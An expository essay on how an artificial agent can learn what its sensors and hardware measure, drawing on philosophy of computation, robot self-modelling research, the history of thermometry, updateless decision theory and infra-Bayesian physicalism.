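Chalmers replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that running a program requires more than going through the right sequence once. If the rock had entered state A in some other way, state B would still have to follow. Putnam's labels cover only what happened in those seven minutes, and a small knock could have put the rock in a state with no label. The rock also needs states that match the parts of the program that didn't run.

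Chalmers shows that this reply isn't enough. A rock with a reliable clock and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it) runs every program without inputs, even by the stricter standard. Inputs make the task harder, but a device that records all its inputs and has a dial runs every program with the same outputs. If such a device always outputs 0, it would count as checking whether each input is prime and then outputting 0 whatever the answer. To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires the program's state to have many parts, each of which corresponds to a separate region of the object and depends on the others in the right way. Very few objects meet this requirement for a complicated program.

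Shagrir argues that theories of this kind still allow one object to run several complex programs at once. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejects Chalmers's appeal to what would have happened in other circumstances. Part of that dispute is about minds, and one can reasonably doubt that events that never occur could affect anyone's experience. But a machine looking for a bridge rule needs to predict what it would observe if things were different, so these other possibilities matter for its task.

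Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks how anyone would use a waterfall to choose chess moves. They would need a program that turns a chess position into a starting state of the waterfall and reads a good move from its final state. Aaronson conjectures that if such a program exists, another one plays equally well without the waterfall, using similar time and memory. The conjecture is unproven and assumes a reasonable way of writing down the waterfall's states, but it suggests a useful test for bridge rules. If a bridge predicts the data just as well without the modelled world, the bridge is computing the predictions by itself. Description length alone can miss this, because a chess program hidden in a bridge might be quite short.

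### When the ambiguity matters

A machine can use either model to predict the trolley's sensor readings. It can also use either to control the trolley, as long as it translates everything that refers to the hidden state. In the rival model, a rule to keep the speed below 5 becomes a rule to keep the fading quantity above −10. If the machine also translates the effects of the brake, both models lead to the same actions.

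The ambiguity causes harm when someone outside the model refers to its hidden state without translating. A designer thinking of the first model might program the machine to keep the second number below 5. If the machine uses the rival model, that number starts at −16 and never rises above zero, so the machine would not brake while the trolley moved at a speed of 8.

A new sensor can cause similar trouble. Suppose the true gain of the scale is 2, but the machine has inferred a gain of 4 and so estimates that an apple weighs 25 grams. This error does no harm while the machine only compares apples. But if engineers then install a new scale and correctly specify its gain as 2, the machine will infer that the apple has doubled in weight.

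An experiment can settle which of two rival models is right if they predict different results, as with the planet and the rocket. The two models of the door predict the same results for every experiment the machine can do with its own sensor. If the machine has the wrong model and the goal of keeping the door closed, it will hold the door open, and its readings will match its predictions. But if someone holds the door closed for a few minutes and tells the machine so, the readings will soon show which model is right.

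## How a machine can learn what its sensors measure

Usually nobody tells a machine facts such as whether a door is closed, so it has to work out what its readings mean by acting and seeing what changes. Every reading comes at the end of a causal chain. Light from a lamp reaches a camera, the camera changes a voltage, the voltage sets some bits in memory, and the bits change the machine's beliefs. If a pixel drops to zero, the lamp may have gone out, a cable may have come loose, or another program may have overwritten the bits. A machine that models the whole chain can often tell these causes apart, because each would lead to a different result when the machine turns the camera or stores the image somewhere else.

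### Starting without labels

In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) studied a program that starts with almost no knowledge of what its inputs and outputs mean. It controls a simulated robot, receiving 29 numbers ten times a second and sending out two, all unlabeled. Twenty-four of the inputs are distances to the nearest object in different directions, one is the battery voltage, and four make up a compass. One distance sensor is broken and always reads 0.2. The two outputs set the speeds of the robot's left and right treads.

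The program first groups its sensors. It sends random commands for five minutes, each lasting a second, and calculates the average difference between every pair of readings:

d(i, j) = average over time of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Neighbouring distance sensors usually point at the same wall, so this average is small for them. The program also compares how often each sensor gives each value, which would separate a touch sensor that reads only 0 or 1 from a camera pixel. Readings from sensors at the front and back of the robot have little in common, but a chain of similar neighbours links these sensors. By following such chains, the program puts the 23 working distance sensors in one group and leaves each of the other six inputs on its own.

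It then lays out the 23 sensors as points so that the distance between any two matches d(i, j) as closely as possible. An exact match could take up to 22 dimensions, but two are nearly enough, and the points then form a ring with a gap where the broken sensor belongs. Another simulated robot had a camera with a five-by-five square grid of light sensors, which moved over a picture of the Oregon coast. The same method recovered the grid.

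Next, the program finds out what its motors do. It tries many combinations of the two outputs and measures how the pattern of readings moves across the ring each time. A statistical method then picks out the main effects, and only two of them match commands the robot can give: turning on the spot, with the treads running in opposite directions, and driving straight ahead. From then on, the program uses them as its controls. Pierce and Kuipers also tried a robot whose motors controlled turning and driving directly, and the program ended up with the same pair.

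Some ambiguity remains, as we would expect from the identifiability theorems. A ring and its mirror image have the same distances between points, so the program can't detect whether it has swapped left and right. A swap does no harm as long as the program uses the same version of the ring when it works out what its motors do.

The program could also use its model to diagnose faults, although Pierce and Kuipers didn't do this. The distance sensors are 15 degrees apart and numbered clockwise from 0 at the front, so sensor 6 points right. Suppose it suddenly gives a very low reading. The table shows what the model predicts if the robot turns 15 degrees clockwise, or if someone fits a new sensor.

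| Cause of the low reading | After the turn | After fitting a new sensor |
|---|---|---|
| A box stands nearby | moves to sensor 5 | stays at sensor 6 |
| Dirt covers the sensor | stays at sensor 6 | disappears |
| The bits in memory are stuck | stays at sensor 6 | stays at sensor 6 |

Each test leaves two of the causes indistinguishable, but the two tests together separate all three.

This learning depends on what Pierce and Kuipers built into the robot's world and the program. The world is continuous, and nothing in it moves except the robot, which stops immediately when its motors stop. The sensor readings contain no noise and change roughly in proportion to the motor commands. Pierce and Kuipers also gave the program its statistical methods and a list of features to look for, such as the smallest reading in a group.

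The program can still go wrong when these assumptions hold. In a room six metres long and half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides of the robot gave similar readings because both pointed at a nearby wall. The program's model of its sensors therefore included a fact about the room. The best layout had four dimensions, and the program found three basic movements instead of two. In a round room, it identified turning and driving correctly but couldn't learn to follow the wall, because its methods rely on situations in which driving leaves the distance to the wall unchanged.

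After exploring a cluttered rectangular room, the program successfully reused its model of the sensors and motors in a T-shaped room. However, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later wrote in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH* that the 1997 work had solved "a very restricted version of this problem". By then, they were trying to extend it to physical robots.

### Learning the theory and the sensors together

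In the narrow room, the program settled on a layout for its sensors before it had learned anything about the room. A machine can instead learn about its sensors and the world together, so that what it learns about the world can improve its interpretation of the sensors. Researchers at DeepMind and Imperial College London approached this in two stages with a system called the Apperception Engine.

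*Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version. The sensor readings arrive as ready-made symbols, such as "sensor a is on", and the engine searches for a short theory that reproduces them. A theory lists objects, their starting states and rules for how they change, and it can include objects that no sensor detects. It must also meet four conditions that make it coherent. For example, a chain of relations must connect every object with every other, and the theory's rules must link each state to the next. The engine's predictions got noticeably worse when Evans and colleagues switched off any of the four conditions.

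In one example, sensors a and b are both on at first, then only a is off, then only b is off, and the cycle repeats. One theory gives each sensor an internal counter with three positions. Another adds a hidden object, c, and places all three in a circle, where each passes its state to the next. The hidden-object theory has length 12 and the counter theory has length 16, so if each unit of length halves a theory's probability, the odds are 16 to 1 for the hidden object. Both theories predict the same readings forever, but an experimenter could distinguish them by switching a off by hand while both sensors were on. Sensor b would then turn off next under the hidden-object theory but stay on under the counter theory.

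This version doesn't have to learn how a signal becomes a symbol, which is much of the bridge. Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of raw input*, added a neural network that sorts raw signals into classes. The engine finds the network's weights and the theory together, by solving a single large logic problem. It chooses the combination with the highest score:

score = −(length of the theory) − Σ log₂(number of different signals in the class)

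The sum runs over all the inputs, and for each one it uses the class that the network puts it in. Suppose the machine receives 00, 10, 01, 11, 01 and 10. The network can put signals that begin with 0 in one class and signals that begin with 1 in another. The theory is then that the two classes alternate, which has a length of 5, and each input takes one bit because its class contains two signals. The score is −5 − 6 = −11. Alternatively, the network can put all four signals in the same class. The theory is then that nothing ever changes, which has a length of 1, but each input takes two bits, so the score is −1 − 12 = −13. The first interpretation scores two bits higher, and the difference grows by one bit with every new input. If the engine counted only the length of the theory, it would choose a bridge that ignored every difference in the data.

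A good theory can also correct the interpretation of a single reading. In one test, the engine received images of handwritten digits that showed 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 1 and so on. The network, which had already learned the ten digits for this test, rated one image as more likely to be a 6 than a 1. The engine correctly read it as a 1, because no theory of similar simplicity put a 6 there. But a simple but false theory could override a good sensor in the same way, as happened with the coin machine that wrongly treated its sensor as faulty.

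A harder test used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. For each of ten recordings, the engine received a series of noisy 20-by-20-pixel images and the player's moves, and had up to 48 hours to find a theory. For three recordings, it found a theory that predicted the remaining steps perfectly. One of those theories was correct for every Sokoban board, however large. Ordinary neural networks improved with more examples but never became completely accurate.

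Evans and colleagues had given the engine the positions of the grid cells' edges and the number of object types, which are substantial parts of the bridge. In a third test, they gave it strings of bits in which each symbol was a short code, but did not give it the length of the codes or the number of symbols. The engine tried different guesses, and the interpretations that scored best also predicted the rest of the string correctly. This is encouraging, but the strings came from patterns as simple as aabbaabb, which are much simpler than video.

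### Robots that learn their own bodies

Research on real robots has made more progress on the narrower question of how a robot's commands move its body. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported on a four-legged robot with eight motorized joints that could work out its own shape. After each movement, the robot's software searched for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted roughly as the robot had. It then looked for a movement that would make these candidates tilt as differently as possible, and the robot performed it. For example, if one candidate has a leg at the front and another has it at the side, lifting that leg should tilt the two bodies in different directions.

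After 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations, the best candidate had its parts connected correctly in 13 of 30 runs. Two versions of the program that chose their movements at random got the connections right in seven and eight runs. The team then removed part of a leg. The robot estimated the leg's new length with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random versions. Using the new model, the robot devised a different gait and could move forward again.

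The robot failed in more than half of the runs before the damage, and it couldn't check its model against its actual body. It had one useful clue in the candidate models, whose predictions tended to differ more when they were less accurate, though the correlation was only 0.43. The team had also given it a physics simulator, the number of body parts and the meaning of every sensor, among other things. After the damage, the software assumed that the parts were still connected as before and only their lengths might have changed. If a tilt sensor had come loose instead, the robot would have had to account for the strange readings by changing the leg lengths in its model.

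Soft robots are harder to model, because rubber can bend anywhere. The soft hand in MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* has no sensors in it at all, and a single camera watches it from outside. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, describe how the system learns, and *Nature* published the work in June 2025. A neural network looks at an image I of the robot and estimates, for each point x in space, a table of numbers J known as a Jacobian. The table gives the movement of that point, δx, for any small change in the motor commands, δu:

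δx = J(x, I) δu

Suppose the hand has two air channels. If a little more pressure in the first would move a fingertip 2 mm to the left, and more pressure in the second wouldn't move it, then the entries for that fingertip are 2 mm left and zero. To train the network, Li and colleagues filmed each robot for two to three hours with twelve depth cameras while it carried out random commands. The network received an image from one camera and predicted how everything would move, without being told which motor moved which part. The researchers then compared its prediction with what another camera recorded.

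After training, the system could control a robot with one camera. It moved the fingers of a rigid hand with errors below 3 degrees per joint, and a cheap arm with loose motors followed a path to within 6 mm on average. When Li and colleagues made a soft platform tilt by gluing a rod with 350 grams of weights to it, the system still brought the platform to within about 7 mm of its target without retraining. It could have done this without learning about the weights, because each new camera image shows how far the robot still has to go, so the system can correct its movements even if its model is somewhat wrong.

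The system was given the part of its bridge rules that covers the cameras. It used existing software to track points in video, and it needed to know where another camera was to predict what that camera would record. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a later system that predicts how pixels will move in the image instead of using a three-dimensional model. This makes it easier to build a very large network, but the network learns less about where things are.

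Chen and Tan (2026) warn in *Analytic Robot Self-Model* that a model can fit images well and still be wrong about how a robot's joints work. Their system learns from images and joint readings what the robot looks like and how its parts move together. To find the joint axes in real units, it also needs a few measured positions of the end of the arm. When they tested it on a real arm with six joints, half of its predictions of where the arm's end would be were within 6.4 mm. For the standard model, even after calibration, the corresponding figure was 11.7 mm.

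A robot may first have to find out which of the bodies it can see is its own. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that shares a room with people and other robots while a fixed camera films them all. The robot knows its 29 joint angles and the direction it is facing, but it has no plan of its body and no label marking which figure it is. It picks the figure whose shape fits its current joint angles, then uses images of that figure to learn a model of its body. This gives it a bridge to its own hardware, but only to the outside of it. If two identical robots moved in step, facing the same way, neither could tell from its joint angles alone which one it was.

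Many of these systems need favourable conditions. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) notes that an earlier method relied on clean outlines of the robot against a white background, and adds steps that remove noise and separate the robot from a cluttered scene. Learning a model also takes a lot of data. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts model learning with methods that search directly for commands that work after damage. These methods can get a robot moving again without identifying the damage, but they often assume that the damaged robot still behaves much as it did before. They also can't help the robot sense the position of its own body, because they don't model the body.

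### How thermometers became trustworthy

A robot can check its distance sensors by driving a known distance, and check its wheels with its distance sensors. But if it trusts neither, it has no reliable measurement to start from. Physicists had the same problem with temperature, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature*.

Suppose someone fills three thermometers with different liquids, marks the freezing and boiling points of water on each as 0 and 100, and divides the space between into equal degrees. NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* reproduce a comparison from the book:

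| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids can expand evenly as it gets hotter. Finding out which one does, if any, would require comparing each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, and so would require a thermometer that is already trusted. A gas thermometer has the same problem. The volume of an ideal gas at constant pressure is proportional to its absolute temperature, but Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that nobody could check whether a real gas behaved this way without already having a trustworthy thermometer.

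Chang's answer is "epistemic iteration", which The HPS Podcast summarizes as starting inquiry from an imperfect position and using the results to correct that position. People could tell hot from cold by touch before they had instruments. A tube of liquid whose readings usually matched touch could then show that touch is unreliable, for instance when the same water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other. Such tubes also helped people find events that always happen at nearly the same temperature, which provided fixed points for a numerical scale.

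Some checks don't need a trusted thermometer. If thermometers of one type disagree when their makers use different glass, they can't all be right. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault used tests of this kind, and air thermometers did better than mercury ones. The tests eliminated some competitors without assuming any theory of heat, though they didn't prove that air expands evenly.

A robot can use imperfect instruments to find errors in one another. It might begin by assuming that each turn of its wheels takes it equally far, then drive towards a wall on a bare floor and note its distance reading after every turn. This gives it a rough scale for the distance sensor. On a carpet, it finds that ten turns change the reading only as much as eight did on the bare floor. Either the wheels slip on carpet or the carpet affects the sensor. If the robot's camera also shows less movement,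 slipping is the better explanation, and the robot can correct its rule about the wheels. It can then check its first measurements for signs of slipping, and correcting for any it finds would improve the distance sensor's scale.

Checking instruments against each other works only if they have different faults. Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. Critics objected, among other things, that nobody had shown that clay shrinks evenly. According to NYU, Chang claims that each of the critics' own methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that the main strength of their methods was that they agreed with each other. Agreement between methods that work in different ways is good evidence because unrelated errors would match only by coincidence. But methods can also share an assumption. If the robot overestimates the size of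 its wheels and used them to calibrate both its distance sensor and its camera, all its instruments will agree on distances that are too long.

Successive correction also doesn't settle which temperature scale is the real one. NYU lists several views. Realists hold that temperature is an objective property and that at most one type of thermometer measures it correctly. Operationalists hold that each type defines its own standard. Others treat the choice as a convention, and the more sophisticated of them recommend the thermometer that makes the laws of physics simplest. This is close to choosing the physics and bridge rule that have the shortest combined description.

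As with the two models of the trolley, the choice of thermometer does harm when someone else's instructions assume a different one. If designers tell a machine to keep a tank at 50 degrees, meaning degrees on a mercury thermometer, but the machine uses a water thermometer, it will keep the tank at nearly 70 degrees on the mercury scale.

### Testing its own hardware

The robot could check its wheels because the distance sensor and camera didn't depend on them. It's harder for a machine to check its memory and processor, because every result passes through them. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a machine examines its own transistors with a microscope, but it still receives the images as ones and zeros.

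Suppose a machine can view its own memory through a microscope and has to learn whether it stores a 1 as a high voltage or a low one. It writes a 1 to a memory cell, looks at the cell, and receives a 1 for that spot in the image. This fits two hypotheses. The first is that a 1 means a high voltage in both the memory and the image, and the second is that it means a low voltage in both. Repeating the test can't show which is right. But if the machine's model includes the fact that a disconnected cell has a low voltage, it can disconnect one and look again. A 0 in the image would support the first hypothesis, and a 1 would support the second.

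The test relies on the microscope, the memory that holds its images and the reasoning that interprets them. The machine can test each of these in turn, for example by storing the images in a different part of memory or running the calculation on another processor. But while it tests one part, it has to assume that most of the others work. If a fault made its reasoning ignore every sign of that fault, the machine could not discover it by testing itself. An outside observer might notice the fault at once, but the machine would still need to process the warning correctly.

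Other tests are dangerous. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover can't try out hundreds of thousands of movements after an accident, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. His robot did most of its experimenting in simulation and performed only 16 physical movements for each model. But a simulation can reveal only the dangers that the machine's model already includes. The robot's broken leg also didn't damage the computer that did the modelling, whereas a machine that tests its own processor could destroy the hardware it needs to learn from the result, as in the extreme case of the anvil problem.

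A machine can reduce the risk of experimenting on its own hardware by copying the contents of a memory cell before changing them, or by experimenting on a spare part. If it knows that its hardware works like that of other machines, it can also learn from their accidents. A test that leaves the machine running can still mislead it. If the test erases the machine's record of its prediction, the machine can no longer discover that the prediction was wrong.

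New sensors create a different difficulty, because the machine has no bridge rule for them yet. Old sensors can help if they still work. Suppose engineers add an infrared camera to a robot. The robot can use its ordinary camera to see where people are and learn how they look in infrared. But the new camera is meant to detect things the ordinary one can't, such as a hot pipe behind a wall, and the robot can't use the ordinary camera to check those readings. It has to extend what it learned from visible objects, much as physicists had to extend their temperature scale to kilns too hot for a mercury thermometer. If the engineers remove the ordinary camera before they install the infrared one, the robot can't compare the two and has to rely on its knowledge of physics and on what it observes when it moves.

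A defender of updateless decision theory argued that an agent using the theory doesn't need a special account of what counts as a sense. A preprocessor could convert its sensory data into some digital format, and the agent would choose the best rule for turning inputs into actions. In the comments to one of Bensinger's posts, Yudkowsky asked how the agent would adjust when someone added a sensor. He thought one could perhaps treat this as a case of an agent building a successor with different senses, but then the agent would have to trust its successor's reasoning, which raises other open problems. He suggested that it might be more natural to have an agent that can treat arbitrary events in its memory as observations and update on them.

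An advantage of this approach is that the input no longer has to arrive at one register that an engineer has chosen in advance. When engineers connect a new sensor, some memory cells begin to change in new ways, and the agent could look for a bridge hypothesis that explains those changes without anyone redefining its inputs. It could do the same for the temperature of its processor or the time a calculation takes.

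But Yudkowsky suggested this without working it out, and an agent that followed it carelessly would make bad mistakes. For example, if the agent could choose which events to count after seeing them, it might count only those that supported what it already believed. To avoid this selection bias, it would also have to update on how it chose the events.

The agent could also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a sensor reading makes the odds 9 to 1 that a door is closed. If the reading is stored in two places and the agent treats the copies as independent, the odds become 81 to 1. The same can happen with the agent's beliefs, which are also stored in its memory. If it recorded its odds of 9 to 1 and then read that record as fresh evidence, it would reach 81 to 1. Recording and rereading the new odds would take it to 6,561 to 1, without any new information about the door. To avoid this, the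 agent has to know which events in its memory are copies or consequences of others. Its bridge hypothesis would therefore have to cover how its own reasoning changes its memory, as well as how the world changes its sensors.

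## Theories that derive the bridge instead of assuming it

A bridge hypothesis that covers an agent's memory and reasoning as well as its sensors is nearly a physical model of the whole agent. A complete model would describe every sensor reading and every change of belief as a physical event. One might then hope to drop the bridge hypothesis, because there would be nothing left for it to connect.

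In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger answers "yes and no". An agent that fully understood itself could stop believing that its data are a fundamentally different kind of thing from the rest of the world. But it would still have to treat the data differently, because its data cause it to update its hypotheses. He compares this with how people talk about minds. Brain science has weakened the belief that mind and matter are separate, yet people still describe thoughts and neurons in different terms because both descriptions are useful.

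This shows that a reasoner needs both data and hypotheses, but not that anyone has to supply a separate rule to connect them. The rule might follow from things the agent has to know anyway. One commenter on the post imagined an agent that represents every perception directly as a change in its model of the world, but that agent would still need a way to decide which change to make when the top left pixel reads 212. Another described a formalism that maps all hypotheses onto an innate model, but the innate model already contains bridging rules. More ambitious theories try to derive the bridge from facts about which programs the world runs, or start from the observer and derive the world.

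### Updateless decision theory

Bensinger's one possible exception was updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), after giving up UDASSA. The agent is a decision algorithm, S, that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensor data, and returns a string Y. The agent treats the world as a program, P, that runs S somewhere inside it, much as a video game runs the code for one of its characters. For each possible Y, the agent works out how P would continue if S returned Y on input X, and it chooses the Y that leads to the history it prefers. P may also contain a different program that always gives the same output as S, such as a copy written in another programming language. The choice of Y then logically determines that program's output too.

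Dai's agent never explicitly updates its probabilities. Suppose X includes a completely black camera image. An ordinary Bayesian agent would lower the probability of every world in which the camera should show something else. When Dai's agent compares its options, it can instead ignore any world in which nothing depends on what S returns for this X, because the choice of Y makes no difference there.

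Dai uses an urn with five red and five white balls to show that this can reproduce ordinary learning. Before each draw, the world program gives S the list of colours so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. The program then adds to a score the logarithm of the probability that S gave to the actual colour. Nothing requires S to update on the list, but the function with the best average score over all possible orders returns the share of red balls among those left, as a Bayesian would. This share is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two.

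In the comments to one of Bensinger's posts, Dai argued that an agent like this needs no bridge hypotheses about its own experiences. He drew an analogy to Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anyone who knows this mathematical fact can make a prediction about the physical world, that no computer will ever find a counterexample. An agent's decision is also a mathematical fact, about what its algorithm returns for a given input. To use mathematics to make predictions, a generally intelligent machine must be able to judge whether a physical object carries out a certain calculation. Dai argued that the same ability would let the machine locate itself in the physical world.

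Another commenter explained informally why a UDT agent might avoid AIXI's failures. If the agent considers dropping an anvil on its computer, it can see that fewer things in the world would depend on its outputs afterwards. Its goals concern the world rather than a reward signal, so it would normally count this as a loss. It could value a faster computer because more things would then depend on its outputs.

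Yudkowsky thought UDT might supply one aspect of the bridge, but he denied that it solved naturalized induction. The theory doesn't specify which worlds the agent should consider or how probable they are, and Dai agreed that this was unsolved. It also doesn't specify how the agent recognises its own algorithm. Nothing in a robot's hardware labels the transistors that run S. If engineers swapped all the ones and zeros in its camera data and rewrote the program to match, the agent would have to recognise that the hardware still did an equivalent calculation. Yudkowsky accepted that a good enough mathematical reasoner should find this obvious, but nobody has such a reasoner, and Dai's post uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine" as a placeholder for one.

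Two other questions were how an agent smaller than its world could reason about objects without simulating every atom, and how it could modify itself. Dai thought answers might follow from a good theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that one lacks the computing power to work out. Yudkowsky compared this to expecting that developing probability theory would reveal the one true prior.

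They disagreed partly about what counts as a solution. Dai thought it was enough to reduce one problem to another that people must solve anyway. Bensinger objected that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or teaches us something, since one could merge every problem in the field by relabelling them. Dai's reduction does teach us something, because it identifies the bridge with a question about computation. But that question is hard, as Putnam's rock shows. Without a definition of what it means for an object to run a program, a UDT agent might find copies of itself everywhere.

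Yudkowsky's question about new sensors also remains open. He raised it as an objection to Dai's suggested preprocessor, whose digital format somebody has to choose. The formal version of the theory in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) requires the set of possible inputs to be given in advance. The agent's goals also need translating. A commenter asked what would happen if designers wrote the world programs in terms of quarks and leptons, and these turned out to be made of something smaller. The reply was that the agent could consider every mathematical structure as a possible world, which makes its goals much harder to state. Dai had already listed translating goals as a major open problem.

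### Sets of probabilities

In November 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that defines what it means for a world to run a program. It builds on their earlier infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses.

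Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent knows only that the probability that a lamp will be on is between 30% and 60%. An ordinary Bayesian would choose one number, such as 45%, but the infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole range and judges each option by its worst case. It would pay at most 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the lamp is on, and at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the lamp is off. It would pay a full dollar for both tickets together, because one of them is certain to win.

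Formally, an infra-Bayesian belief is a set of "contributions". A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its numbers may add up to less than 1. If the set contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one, and if it contains two contributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. The agent minimizes its expected loss under whichever member of the set is worst for it, without treating any member as more likely than another.

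### Which programs the world runs

Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses cover mathematics as well as physics. A computational universe, y, is a list of outputs, one for each program in some finite set. Only one list is correct, but an agent may not know which, just as a person may not know whether a 200-digit number is prime. A physical state, x, is a complete description of the physical world under some ontology, and different hypotheses can use different ontologies. A hypothesis, Θ, is a set of contributions over pairs (y, x), so it specifies which physical states can go with which outputs.

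The bridge transform adds a third item, α, a set of computational universes that the physical world doesn't distinguish between. If every member of α gives the same output for a program, the world counts as running that program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025), which presents a later version of the theory, uses the example of 7 × 9. If one member of α gives the answer 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the world can depend on the answer to 7 × 9, so nobody can have typed it into a working calculator, worked it out in their head or arranged 63 items in a 7-by-9 grid.

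A contribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

- It gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
- Take any function s that assigns a computational universe to each computational universe. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, delete the triples in which s(y) is not a member of α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

The idea behind the second condition is that if the world doesn't register a program's output, the hypothesis should also allow the same world with a different output.

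Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. The physical world consists of a lamp. In the first hypothesis, the lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. The transform implies that a world with this lamp runs the program. To see why, suppose the output is 1 and the lamp is on, but the world doesn't run the program. Then α contains both 0 and 1. Let s change every output to 0. Since 0 is in α, we keep the triple, which now combines an output of 0 with a lamp that is on. The hypothesis doesn't allow this combination. If the world does run the program, α contains only 1. The same change then produces an output that isn't in α, so we delete the triple and there is no conflict.

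In the second hypothesis, the lamp ignores the program and is always off. The lamp can stay off when we change the output from 1 to 0, so the world may not be running the program. But the transform also allows that the world is running it, because if α contains only the actual output, we delete every triple whose output changes, and no conflict can arise. The transform can therefore never show that a world isn't running a program, although it can show that one is.

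Many worlds fall between these two. Suppose the lamp matches the program's output 80% of the time. This is equivalent to a lamp that copies the program 60% of the time and otherwise goes on or off at random, because 60% plus half of the remaining 40% is 80%. Kosoy and Appel prove a general formula for one program with two possible outputs. If p₀ and p₁ are the probability distributions over physical states for outputs 0 and 1, then

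highest probability that the program isn't running = 1 − d(p₀, p₁)

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p₀ and p₁ give to the same event. For this lamp, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 40%.

### How the agent finds itself

The transform serves as a bridge rule when the program is the agent's own code, G, which takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. Suppose a robot runs G and raises or lowers its arm after seeing the colour of a room. If the room is red, the position of the arm depends on what G returns for "red" but not on what it returns for "green". Under the transform, the world therefore runs G on "red", and in this theory that is what it means for the agent to see red. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a standard class of Cartesian hypotheses, the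 transform picks out exactly the histories that occur.

Their agent also differs from Dai's in how it handles memory. UDT makes the agent responsible for every copy of itself that receives a given input, including copies with faked memories. Kosoy and Appel think no agent could be guaranteed to learn under these conditions, because learning requires trusting one's memory. In their theory, a choice counts only for histories in which the world also ran G at every earlier step.

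Kosoy and Appel hope to remove the penalty for the bridge's complexity. They argue that a Cartesian agent initially finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust in space as that it is a robot, since a bridge to either takes about as many bits to specify. Defenders of Solomonoff induction can answer that even a thousand-bit bridge adds only about a thousand bits to the predictor's loss. Kosoy and Appel reply that practical learners can lose far more. If an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password of n binary digits, it may need up to 2ⁿ attempts to find it. In their theory, hypotheses are about physics and computation and include no bridge rule, so there is none to penalize. This should also weaken simulation hypotheses whose advantage comes from the penalty on bridge rules.

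The saving is plausible but unproven. A hypothesis still has to specify how physical states depend on the outputs of programs, and for a robot made of transistors that relationship could be complicated. The length of its description depends on how the prior encodes hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel leave the choice of a natural simplicity prior as an open problem, and they haven't proved that their agent learns faster than a Cartesian one.

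Physicalism also has an advantage that doesn't depend on description length, which is that it gives the agent a reason to favor hypotheses that explain its existence. A Cartesian agent takes its existence for granted, but a physicalist hypothesis can contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many. The agent's choices matter only in worlds that run G, so hypotheses that predict its existence have more influence on what it does. It therefore has a reason to take evolution seriously if evolution explains how it came to exist. Hypotheses that contain a copy of the agent for every possible history usually have little influence, because everything happens in them whatever the agent chooses. This helps address the worry that every rock runs every program.

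The theory also changes how an agent can have goals about diamonds. De Blanc looked for a map from the states of a new model to the states of an old one. Kosoy and Appel point out that such a map is a kind of bridge rule and has the same defects. For example, once a hypothesis contains a map that finds paperclips, it becomes only slightly more complex if it also says that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red. Kosoy and Appel instead define goals in terms of computations. A designer first chooses a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, such as classical chemistry. A history that contains diamonds then counts as real if the world runs the program that simulates it.

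This would let the goal keep its definition when the ontology changes. But a quantum world follows classical chemistry only approximately, so it may not run exactly the program the designer intended. Kosoy and Appel suggest allowing the chosen theory to leave some predictions open, but they didn't know how to handle a theory that involves chance.

### Why ordinary probability makes the transform trivial

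If the agent's beliefs are ordinary probabilities, the transform implies that nearly every program is running. Suppose the agent gives each of a program's two outputs a probability of 50%, and the lamp is always off. If the world isn't running the program, α contains both outputs, and the hypothesis must still allow the result when every output is changed to 0. But that change gives an output of 0 a probability of 100%, and the hypothesis allows only 50%. The transform therefore rules out every full probability distribution in which the program isn't certain to be running, even though the lamp has nothing to do with the program. Some contributions that add up to less than 1 still pass. The problem disappears if the agent instead uses a set of distributions that leaves the output completely open, because an output of 0 can then have any probability up to 100%.

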